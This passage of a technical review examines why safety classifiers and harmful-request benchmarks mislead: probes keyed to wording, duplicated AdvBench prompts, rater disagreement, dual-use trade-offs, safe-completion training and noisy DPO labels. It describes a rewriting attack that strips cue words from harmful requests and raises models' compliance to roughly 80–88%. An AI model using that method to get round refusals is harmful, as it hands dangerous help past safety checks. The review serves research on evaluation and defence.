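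The probes were less accurate on prompts from other datasets. Wang and colleagues summarise the loss as 15 to 99 percentage points, but it was only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a benign dataset the probes had not seen, and 56 to 99 points on AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful prompts. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts benign, whatever the prompts asked for.

Because each of these test sets contains only one class, accuracy on HarmBench is the probe's sensitivity and accuracy on Dolly is its specificity. One probe, trained on a 27-billion-parameter model, flagged none of the HarmBench requests as harmful and classified 89.8% of the Dolly prompts as benign. This gives a Youden's J of about −0.10, slightly worse than guessing. These figures depend on a fixed cutoff, and a probe with a badly placed cutoff can still rank harmful prompts above benign ones. Wang and colleagues report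 accuracy rather than AUROC, so these figures don't show whether this probe did.

The failure itself doesn't show what the probes had learned. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out.

A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, correctly classified 84% to 100% of held-out prompts when trained on the same data as the probes. Its accuracy was above 95% for most combinations of datasets. Wording was therefore enough to separate harmful from benign prompts. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording, but the results from the model's first layer suggest that they may have. Probes using only that layer, before the model has done much processing, already reached 94% to 98% accuracy.

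The next, more direct control used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. A probe that responds to harm should classify these harmless versions as benign, but across three models and four benchmarks, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer had the sentence form of the originals. For AdvBench, with Alpaca as the benign training data, the share flagged fell from 74–79% to 0.2–17%. The content was harmless both times, so the sentence form must have caused most of the false alarms.

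Individual words caused other errors. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that contain alarming words.

Sentence form may also explain why the probes missed so much of AdvBench and HarmBench. One of the two harmful training sets consisted of questions, while the benign training prompts were mostly instructions. AdvBench and HarmBench are also mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to treat instructions as benign would label nearly all of their prompts benign.

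Classifiers that evaluate responses can also rely on style. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that a word-based detector of successful attacks had mainly learned the style of step-by-step instructions, including phrases such as "start by". It flagged harmless explanations and missed harmful answers written in another style.

Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent in probing. The problem persisted across the other classifiers and layers they tried, and in models both before and after safety training. But they did not try training data in which harmful and harmless requests share the same form. Their training data contained hardly any harmless text phrased like AdvBench, so the probes could fit it without learning to tell harm from phrasing. Wu and Wei trained probes on pairs that do share their form, and on plain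 requests every model size they tested eventually reached an AUROC of 0.90. Their test pairs were new but written in the same way as the training pairs, so this doesn't show that the probes would work on requests from another source. It does suggest that the activations carry usable information about harm, and that probes can succeed on ordinary datasets without using it. Training that pushes the two classes apart also risks separating them by form rather than harm.

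Wang and colleagues also believe the models understand harm, because three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly when asked directly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, which differ so much in wording that a keyword rule might do nearly as well. Asking the models about the harmless twins would have been a better test.

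### Near-duplicates and overt wording in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that the two most widely used lists of harmful requests contain too many copies of the same request and too many phrases that no sensible attacker would use.

Duplication was measured with a sentence encoder that scores how similar two requests are, where 1 means identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy with a similarity of at least 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication. At 0.85, 16% of its requests had a near-copy, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems.

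The comparison with mathematics problems is a little unfair, because each of those problems describes a different situation, while an encoder gives similar embeddings to short commands that open with the same words. But the duplication in AdvBench is still serious. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group at a threshold of 0.9, only 207 of the 520 were left. If near-copies always produce the same outcome, the full list carries about as much information as those 207. The 95% margin of error around an attack success rate of 50% is then about 6.8 points, compared with 4.3 points for 520 independent requests. The copies also distort the average, because a request that appears in ten versions counts ten times.

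Models comply with harmful requests far more often when overt phrases are removed. Golchin and Wetter listed the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found many like "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They then had a model rewrite the requests without such cues while keeping the harmful intent, and sent both versions to ten models. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% for the rewritten ones. HarmBench showed a similar rise, with rates of 10.55% before rewriting and 79.10% after it. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark they had not used when designing the procedure, the rate went from 3.54% to 88.06%. Most of the ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates can't be applied to current systems, but the gap was large for every model tested.

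Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models had refused the original requests more because of their cues than their intent. This follows only if the rewritten requests were as harmful as the originals and removing the cues caused the change in the models' responses.

The evidence that the rewritten requests kept their original harm is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and graded the responses. For each request, it received a description of the original harm and had to rate the response as safer if the rewriting had lost that harm. An attack counted as successful only if the response was both unsafe and practically useful. Three human experts rated 100 of the responses, and their majority verdict on safety matched GPT-5.1's in 90 cases. The paper reports no human check of the rewritten requests.

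An agreement of 90% also means less when most responses fall into one class. GPT-5.1 rated about 88% of the responses to the rewritten AdvBench requests unsafe. If the experts saw a similar mix, a grader that called everything unsafe would have agreed with them almost as often. The grading prompt for the original requests, unlike the one for the rewritten requests, covered harm but not practical use, so the unsafe rates for the two sets don't measure quite the same thing.

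These weaknesses are too small to explain the whole rise. The lower end of the 95% interval for agreement is 83%. Even if GPT-5.1 had wrongly called 17% of all responses harmful, the ASR on AdvBench would still be about 70%. The models very likely answered most of the rewritten requests in a way that people would consider harmful.

The cause of the rise is less certain, because the rewriting changed more than the cue words, and Golchin and Wetter also present the procedure as an attack method. Part of the rise may come from the other changes. Golchin and Wetter do not report a comparison that makes those changes but keeps the cue words, which would have shown how much. They also do not measure how real attackers write. They cite earlier work on adversarial behaviour and assert that even unskilled attackers rarely use such open language.

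The blunt wording is also partly deliberate, because HarmBench relies on an attack method to disguise each request. An attack success rate (ASR) of 3.86% for unaltered requests reflects how often models refuse when there is no attack, so reporting it as robustness would be a mistake. The criticism applies more strongly to people who report it that way, or who train a filter or a probe on the raw lists.

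Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a company that sells data labelling, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that free public datasets are inadequate. The duplication figures are easy to check because the datasets are public. Another group should repeat the ASR measurements, using a separate model as grader and having people read the rewritten requests.

### The choice of benign examples

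How easily a classifier can separate harmful from benign requests depends on both classes, and researchers have tended to choose the benign one less carefully. When the benign examples are everyday chat, the classifier can use many differences besides harm, such as topic, tone, length and sentence form.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, changed only the benign set. Their method, which uses no trained classifier, measures how uncertain the model is about the next word at each point in a prompt, as read from a middle layer. The score is the share of steps at which that uncertainty moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model, which is down for two of the models and up for the third. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The benign prompts came first from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations,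 and the benign part of WildJailbreak, and then from JailbreakBench.

JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) points out that the dataset's two classes therefore differ in harmfulness rather than subject.

| Mean AUROC over three harmful datasets | Benign prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Benign prompts from JailbreakBench |
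|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The scores in the last column are below 0.5, which means that the method usually ranked the benign prompt as the more harmful of the two. Scores close to 0.5 would have meant that the signal had vanished. Nikolenko and colleagues infer that their score tracks how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They have not compared it with simple measures such as prompt length, so length may account for some of the original result.

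WildJailbreak was made for research on jailbreaks, yet its benign prompts were easier to tell from harmful ones than ordinary UltraChat conversations were. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the AUROC for separating benign prompts from StrongREJECT's harmful ones was 0.936 with WildJailbreak and 0.790 with UltraChat.

Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the drop on JailbreakBench is a diagnosis rather than a failure, because most requests in real use are routine. They have a point, since everyday requests are the right test of how often a filter would interrupt everyday users. But a high score on such requests does little to show how the filter would treat a novelist writing about drug use or a teacher preparing a lesson on fraud, and false alarms are likely to be concentrated among users like these. A single AUROC over both kinds of request would depend mostly on the proportions the researcher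 chose, so the two results are better reported separately.

In *AgentDrift*, how well keywords separate hijacked from benign runs depends on which benign runs are used for comparison. At least one suspicious keyword appeared in 71.0% of the hijacked runs and 23.9% of the ordinary benign ones, so a rule that flags any run with a keyword would have a Youden's J of 0.47 on these two groups. The collection also includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks, and 97.3% of them contain a keyword. If these replace the ordinary benign runs in the comparison, the rule's J falls to −0.26.

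## What limits robustness when harmful and benign requests overlap?

Minimal pairs and better benign examples can stop a classifier from relying on wording, but they help only when the text is enough to determine whether a request is harmful. Neither these methods nor relabelling can resolve dual-use requests, where people with harmful and legitimate purposes send the same text, or contested requests, where careful readers understand the text but still disagree about whether answering it would do harm.

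### The same text from different senders

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a person who asks how to regain access to an account. The same answer would also help someone break into another person's account. If 1,000 people send exactly the same text and 300 of them mean harm, the model must treat all 1,000 alike or choose at random.

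| Rule | Harmful senders who get an answer | Legitimate senders who get a refusal | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 300 | 0 | 300 (30%) |
| Answer half the time, at random | 150 | 350 | 500 (50%) |
| Always refuse | 0 | 700 | 700 (70%) |

No rule can have an error rate below 30%. A rule that answers with probability q makes errors on 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) of the senders, which is smallest when q = 1. If a refusal counts as a verdict of "harmful", Youden's J is 0 for every rule in the table, because each one refuses harmful and legitimate senders at the same rate.

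The rule that makes the fewest errors doesn't necessarily do the least damage. Let H be the damage from one harmful answer and R the damage from one unwarranted refusal. If 300 of 1,000 senders mean harm, always answering does 300H of damage and always refusing does 700R, so refusing is better once H is more than about 2.3 times R. If only one sender in 1,000 means harm, refusing is better only if H is more than 999 times R. H may well be that large relative to R for some questions about dangerous viruses, but this is unlikely for a question about a locked account.

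Over all requests, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of a text's senders who mean harm. If 5% of requests are like the account question and the sender's intent is clear from the text in the rest, the minimum is 1.5%. Information from outside the text can lower it. If 500 of the 700 legitimate senders could prove that the account is theirs, the developer could answer them and refuse the other 500 people, making 200 errors instead of 300.

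Public datasets can't supply p. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found very few that contain natural conversations with a model. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who built them. Even a log of real requests would record what people typed but not what they wanted the answer for.

The value of p also depends on how the model behaves. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows two requests for the same actions that differ only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. People who mean harm can switch to whichever wording gets an answer, so they should make up a larger share of those who use it.

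Linder and colleagues conclude that a refusal policy should weigh the likely harms and benefits of an answer and ignore the user's stated purpose. They rate a request on five scales: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A request to check a private codebase for common security flaws rates low on the first scale. A request that also asks for working exploits rates higher, because the model would then do the main technical work of an attack.

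The last scale records an expert's guess at something like 1 − p, and the others record guesses at H and R. The ratings therefore make the trade-off explicit but don't remove it, and Linder and colleagues let each organisation choose its own cutoff. They also concede that rating one request at a time misses an attack spread over many small requests.

### Dual-use requests in over-refusal tests

XSTest, an over-refusal test set, has 250 hand-written safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Nearly all of them are clearly safe or unsafe when read in full, so refusing one of the safe prompts is a real mistake. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests into ones that only seem harmful. Other models checked the results, but this process is likely to let some dual-use requests through.

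If the account question were in such a set, the test would count every refusal as an error, even though 30% of the refusals would stop someone who meant harm. If the same question were also on a list of harmful requests, every answer would count as a successful attack, even though 70% of the answers would go to legitimate users. No model that reads only the text could get a perfect score on both tests. Any change to how the model handles this question that improved one score would lower the other by the same number of items.

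### When careful raters disagree

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset with an unusually large number of safety ratings for each conversation. Its smaller part has 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each of 123 American raters, recruited for a mix of ages and ethnic groups, judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. They counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

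A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert called the reply unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. The share of unsafe replies is therefore 26 percentage points higher under the expert labels than under the majority labels. If these were the results of an attack, the choice of labels alone would change the ASR by 26 points.

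Values explain only part of that gap. The experts also write rating guidelines for a living and may apply a stricter standard or spot problems that the others miss. Many of the conversations are also mild. The experts classed more than 40% of the 350 as benign. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces an item from the larger part of DICES, and in that item the chatbot only tells someone that they don't have to talk to it. DICES is therefore better evidence about bias, politics and tone than about instructions for building a weapon, where people probably agree more.

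Agreement is also poor on requests near the boundary between harmful and benign, such as Neuwinger and colleagues' softened ones. Models used as labellers do no better. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to label 300 requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The requests were for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people.

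| Model | Safe | Dual-use | Unsafe (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| Command-A | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 25% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 59% | 28% |

All six models were given the same written definitions. Their results were much closer on 56 requests about violence, self-harm and crime, where none labeled more than about 7% safe. The 300 requests are variations on only 50 originals, so how a model labels a few originals can shift its total substantially.

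Aroyo and colleagues want datasets to keep the whole distribution of ratings. A single label hides disagreement and can also be unstable. Suppose 40% of a large population would call a response unsafe. A panel of three, voting by majority, will call it unsafe 35% of the time, so two such panels will give it opposite labels in about 46% of cases. A panel of 104 would almost always label it "safe", which is stable but wouldn't show that 40% of people disagree.

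Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution of ratings mixes sincere disagreement with carelessness, and that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. One of their grounds for dropping a rater was giving every conversation the same label. That rule catches people who click without reading, but it would also remove someone who honestly found nothing unsafe.

One argument for a single fixed label is that a model has to do something with each request. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists categories of request that call for a refusal or a partial answer, and a model can't follow such a rule for 33% of a request. Linder and colleagues point out that developers typically derive their training data from a written policy, so vagueness in the policy ends up in the model. A fixed definition also makes it possible to say that a label is wrong.

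For scoring attacks, the label that follows a written policy seems better, because two teams can apply the same rule and check each other's work. The individual ratings are still worth publishing alongside it, so that readers can recompute the attack success rate without the contested responses. If one model beats another only when those responses are included, the comparison depends on the policy as much as on the models.

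### How far apart must the two classes be?

Research on image recognition has a precise condition under which a robust classifier is possible. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two points with different labels lie at least 2r apart. For two classes A and B, they define

f(x) = [dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)] / 2r

and assign x to A when f(x) is positive and to B when it is negative. For a point in A, the distance to A is 0 and the distance to B is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. An attacker who moves the point by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and so changes f by less than 1. The sign stays the same, and the classifier is still right.

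Yang and colleagues checked the condition on four image datasets. They measured distance as the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart. Attacks in this literature usually change each value by at most 0.031, so the classes needed to be only twice that, or 0.062, apart. The other three datasets also met the condition after they excluded a handful of examples, including duplicate images with conflicting labels. The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The robust training methods that Yang and colleagues tested did much worse on new images than on training images.

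A dual-use request is like one of those duplicates. Its harmful and legitimate copies are zero distance apart, so the separation condition fails however weak the attacker is. Yang and colleagues could reasonably set their duplicates aside because a photograph of a house number has a correct label. Deleting dual-use requests from a dataset would only hide the overlap between harmful and legitimate use.

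Even without identical copies, there is no agreed way to state the separability condition for text. The number of differing words is a poor measure of distance, because the two halves of a minimal pair differ in only a few words but have opposite labels, while two versions of the same harmful request may share hardly any words. A distance based on a sentence encoder would mostly reflect topic.

The attacker's input has no natural limit either. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with image classification, where researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image. The limit is a rough guarantee that a picture of a cat still shows a cat, because a model that answers "dog" when the picture has become a dog is correct. A language model should never produce harmful content, whatever the input, so the attacker may send any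 text and doesn't have to keep it close to an original prompt.

Rando and colleagues add that "harmful" has no formal definition, so the classes themselves are unclear. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also notes that a model can respond to the same input in many ways, so a test of robustness has to compare whole distributions of responses. A researcher can still choose a distance and prove a guarantee for it, for example against changes to three words, but that guarantee would not cover a rewrite of the whole sentence.

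### What happens when a model fits wrong labels exactly

Label noise can create weak points even where the true classes are far apart. Large neural networks can often reproduce every label in their training data, including wrong ones, and still do well on ordinary test examples. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proved that such a model can nevertheless be easy to attack.

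A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that every request is a point on a line from 0 to 1 and that all requests are harmless. Annotators mistakenly label each training example "harmful" with probability η = 1%, and the attacker can move a point by up to ρ = 0.05. A classifier that fits the training data exactly must answer "harmful" at each mislabelled point. Even if it is right everywhere else, so that its error on new, unaltered requests is 0, the attacker can cause an error on any request within 0.05 of a mislabelled training point. Away from the ends of the line, the chance that a request is this close to a mislabelled point is 1 − (1 − 2ρη)^m, where m is the number of training examples.

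| Training examples | Wrong labels, on average | Requests open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99.995% |

The rate of label noise is 1% in every row. More data makes things worse here, because the mislabelled points fill up the line.

The example assumes that the classifier fits every label, that errors strike at random, and that the training data is dense enough to put a mislabelled point within the attacker's reach. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem also needed the data to lie in fairly dense clusters, each containing only one class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the conditions about clusters. For data confined to a bounded region, they showed that at least a quarter of it is open to attack with probability 1 − δ once

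m ≥ (8N/η) × log(2N/δ)

where N is the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the data. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also finds that fitting noise greatly increases vulnerability, even where the true model is itself robust.

N, the number of training examples the theorem requires, is small when the data lie on a line but enormous in almost every other case. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Paleka and Sanyal calculate that N would be at least 10^784, yet experiments show a strong effect with 50,000 images. They prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, so the theorem can't be the full explanation. They suspect that neural networks spread the effect of a wrong label further than necessary.

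Training methods designed for robustness fit less of the label noise. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. Ordinary training reproduced all the labels. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked versions of its examples, failed to reproduce 997 labels, 994 of which were random. Thousands of images had random labels, so the model still fitted most of the noise. The same methods also tend not to fit rare examples with correct labels, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

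Human labeling errors seem to reduce robustness less than random ones. On a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by people, with about 9% of the labels wrong, Paleka and Sanyal found that a model was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. Random errors at the same rate did more harm. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to people mostly mislabeling unusual images, since a wrong label in a sparse region makes few other images vulnerable. Suppose that half the data lies in 10 common clusters and half in 10,000 rare ones, and that one wrong label makes its whole cluster vulnerable. About 50 of 100 random errors would fall in the common clusters, affecting nearly all of them and so almost half the data. If all 100 errors fell in rare clusters, they would affect at most 0.5% of the data.

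This is less reassuring for safety data than for photographs. The calculation assumes that an attack starts from a typical example, whereas someone attacking a language model can write any request and so aim for the rare cluster. It's also unclear how far the theorems apply to language models, since developers often stop safety training long before a model reproduces every label. Still, the theorems suggest that giving opposite labels to near-identical dual-use requests may make a model easier to attack, because a flexible model can fit both labels only by finding a small difference in wording, which an attacker can then use.

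### Judging the response instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give a similar example. The company's o3 model, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, supplied full technical details when asked about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a differently worded request for the same details. They propose "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as is safe, regardless of who is asking, instead of sorting requests into harmful and benign.

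Training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Take some invented scores. A detailed and dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The formula also lets helpfulness make up for small violations. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would beat the safe overview, so a lot depends on how strictly the grader scores borderline text.

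The model could answer the account question by describing the official recovery process to all 1,000 senders. The 700 would get most of what they need and the 300 very little. The model would no longer have to guess who means harm, so the 30% floor wouldn't apply. This works only if the useful part of an answer can be separated from the dangerous part. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that read images, marks a response correct if it describes the image and warns about dangerous content in it. The test excludes requests to transcribe text in the image, because a faithful transcription can't be made safer.

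Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. They compared two experimental models that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The experimental model with safe completion was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe overall on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on those about illicit acts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

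People also compared the responses to 2,000 requests, mostly without knowing OpenAI's policy, since the reviewers received no copy of it.

| | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental models: responses rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Experimental models: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: responses rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

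The gain in helpfulness looks solid, since human reviewers and automatic graders both found it. On malicious requests the gain is more than one point on a four-point scale, but its size partly reflects how responses are scored. A bare refusal gets 1 and a refusal with safety advice gets 2, so a model can gain a point just by adding advice. The safety results come from ordinary use, not from attackers who had adapted to the new training. They would not reveal someone collecting permitted fragments over many conversations, which is the problem Linder and colleagues raise.

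A model trained this way still has to sort some requests, because it should refuse when a user states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) changes less. It keeps the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, but makes the refusals more constructive. The 30% floor still applies to a model built that way.

Safe completion also needs labels for its outputs. OpenAI's policy prohibits "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. It allows an overview of how car thieves work but not a usable guide, and there are many levels of detail between the two. In the evaluation, an automatic grader labelled every response safe or unsafe, including the borderline ones. Raters can disagree about those labels too, and the DICES ratings are judgements of a chatbot's replies. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues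 had their six models grade answers to the advice requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one to label most of them unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all.

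## What do wrong labels do to preference-based safety training?

Developers often train a model to respond safely using preference pairs. If the label on a pair is backwards, training pushes the model toward the worse response, and the standard method pushes harder as the model gets better at everything else. Several corrections reduce the damage when such errors are random, but they don't help with correctly labeled pairs in which the chosen response is still harmful.

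### How a flipped pair pulls on the model

The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model π on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares π with a frozen copy, π_ref, made before training. For a prompt x with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the scaled margin is

m = β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

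The margin starts at 0 and becomes positive if training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. The DPO loss is

L(m) = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here σ(m) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. Training follows the gradient of this loss:

∇L = −β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

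The bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The pair's weight, σ(−m), is 0.5 at the start of training, falls to 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 if the margin drops to −2. Pairs that the model ranks against their labels therefore get the largest weights.

This is sensible if the labels are right, since training concentrates on the model's mistakes. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also amplifies the effect of a wrong label. Suppose a model has learned from many correct pairs to prefer refusals to burglary instructions by a margin of 2. On a flipped pair of the same kind, where the instructions are labelled "chosen", its margin is −2. The flipped pair has a weight of 0.88 and each correct pair has 0.12, so one flipped pair has as much weight as about seven correct ones. At a margin of 4, it would have as much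 weight as 55.

If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, and the model can't tell which, the effects of the correct and flipped labels cancel when 0.8 × σ(−m) = 0.2 × σ(m). At that point, m = log 4, or about 1.39, and the model gives the safer response a probability of 80%, however clear the case is. Liang and colleagues prove a general version. If the true preference probability is p and the flip rate is e, DPO can at best learn p + (1 − 2p)e. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 95% becomes 77%, while a preference of 50% doesn't change. Random flips therefore do the most damage to clear-cut preferences, which should ideally include the choice between a refusal and a dangerous answer.

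The learned probability stays on the correct side of 50% as long as e is below one half, so random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. This assumes the model learns one preference for all similar pairs. A large model may instead fit some flipped pairs individually, which can create weak points like those in the theory of fitted noise.

### Corrections for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse two corrections for labels that all have the same known probability e of being flipped. The older one, conservative DPO, counts each label as right with probability 1 − e and as backwards with probability e:

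L_c(m) = (1 − e) L(m) + e L(−m)

The slope of this loss is e − σ(−m), which is zero when σ(−m) = e, or m = log((1 − e)/e). At e = 0.2, the loss is smallest at a margin of log 4. Training pushes larger margins back down, which stops the model from becoming very confident about any label, right or wrong.

Conservative DPO in effect adds more noise to labels that are already noisy, so it does not undo the flips. When 20% of the labels are flipped, its average loss is 0.68 L(m) + 0.32 L(−m), with m now measured in the true direction. The minimum is at m = log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, compared with 1.39 for ordinary DPO on the same data.

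Chowdhury and colleagues' own correction, robust DPO, starts from the result they want. The average loss over the possible flips should equal the DPO loss on the true label, whichever way round the pair is:

(1 − e) R(m) + e R(−m) = L(m)

(1 − e) R(−m) + e R(m) = L(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, gives

R(m) = [(1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

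Take e = 0.2 and a model that prefers the truly better response by a scaled margin of 2.

| Loss | Label correct (80%) | Label flipped (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 |
| Robust DPO | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 |

With correct labels throughout, the DPO loss would be 0.127, and only the robust loss returns this value on average.

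The correction divides by 1 − 2e, which is Youden's J for a label with error rate e in both directions, so it breaks down as e approaches 50%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with d parameters and n preference pairs, that the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e). Matching the bound for clean labels takes 2.8 times as many pairs at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

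Robust DPO also relies heavily on averaging. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simplify the gradient weights to σ(−m) − e for conservative DPO and σ(−m) + e/(1 − 2e) for robust DPO. Robust DPO therefore adds the same amount to the weight of every pair, including the flipped ones (one third at e = 0.2). This added weight cancels the bias only if flipped and correct pairs act on the same preference. If the model can fit a flipped pair separately, robust DPO pushes it towards the wrong answer more strongly than DPO does, and keeps pushing because the loss has no lower limit.

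A third option is to write down the exact probability of seeing the recorded label, allowing for flips, and take its logarithm:

−log[(1 − e) σ(m) + e σ(−m)]

Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss and rejected it, because its average over the flips differs from the DPO loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrive at the same formula, apart from a constant, and show that it still has its minimum in the right place. Its weights behave quite differently from the others. These are the values at e = 0.2:

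| Scaled margin | DPO | Conservative | Robust | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

Only the exact likelihood gives little weight to a pair once the model's prediction strongly contradicts its label. That is useful when the label is wrong, but the prediction may also contradict a correct label because the example is unusual. If most training pairs with the word "kill" in the prompt have a refusal as the chosen response, a correctly labeled pair whose chosen response answers the question about killing a Python process would look like it had a flipped label. Training would then give little weight to one of the few examples that could prevent over-refusal.

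Wang and colleagues add that developers don't need to know e precisely, since guessing too high still leads to the right preference. Their proof assumes that every pair has one answer that is certainly better. On a pair where careful people split 70 to 30, a loss set for 30% flips would treat the minority's view as error and teach the model that the majority answer is certainly right.

### When the chosen response is harmful

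All these corrections address reversed labels. Only about 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have reversed labels, according to the filter counts, and every loss above reduces to ordinary DPO when e = 0. But both responses are unsafe in about 82% of the pairs. Suppose that both explain how to break into a car and the chosen one leaves out a step. The label is correct, but the gradient still raises the probability of a harmful response. Assuming a higher flip rate wouldn't help, because the other response is more harmful.

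The DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two responses, so it can also fall while both become less likely. But the loss doesn't require this, and the pair contains no example of a safe answer.

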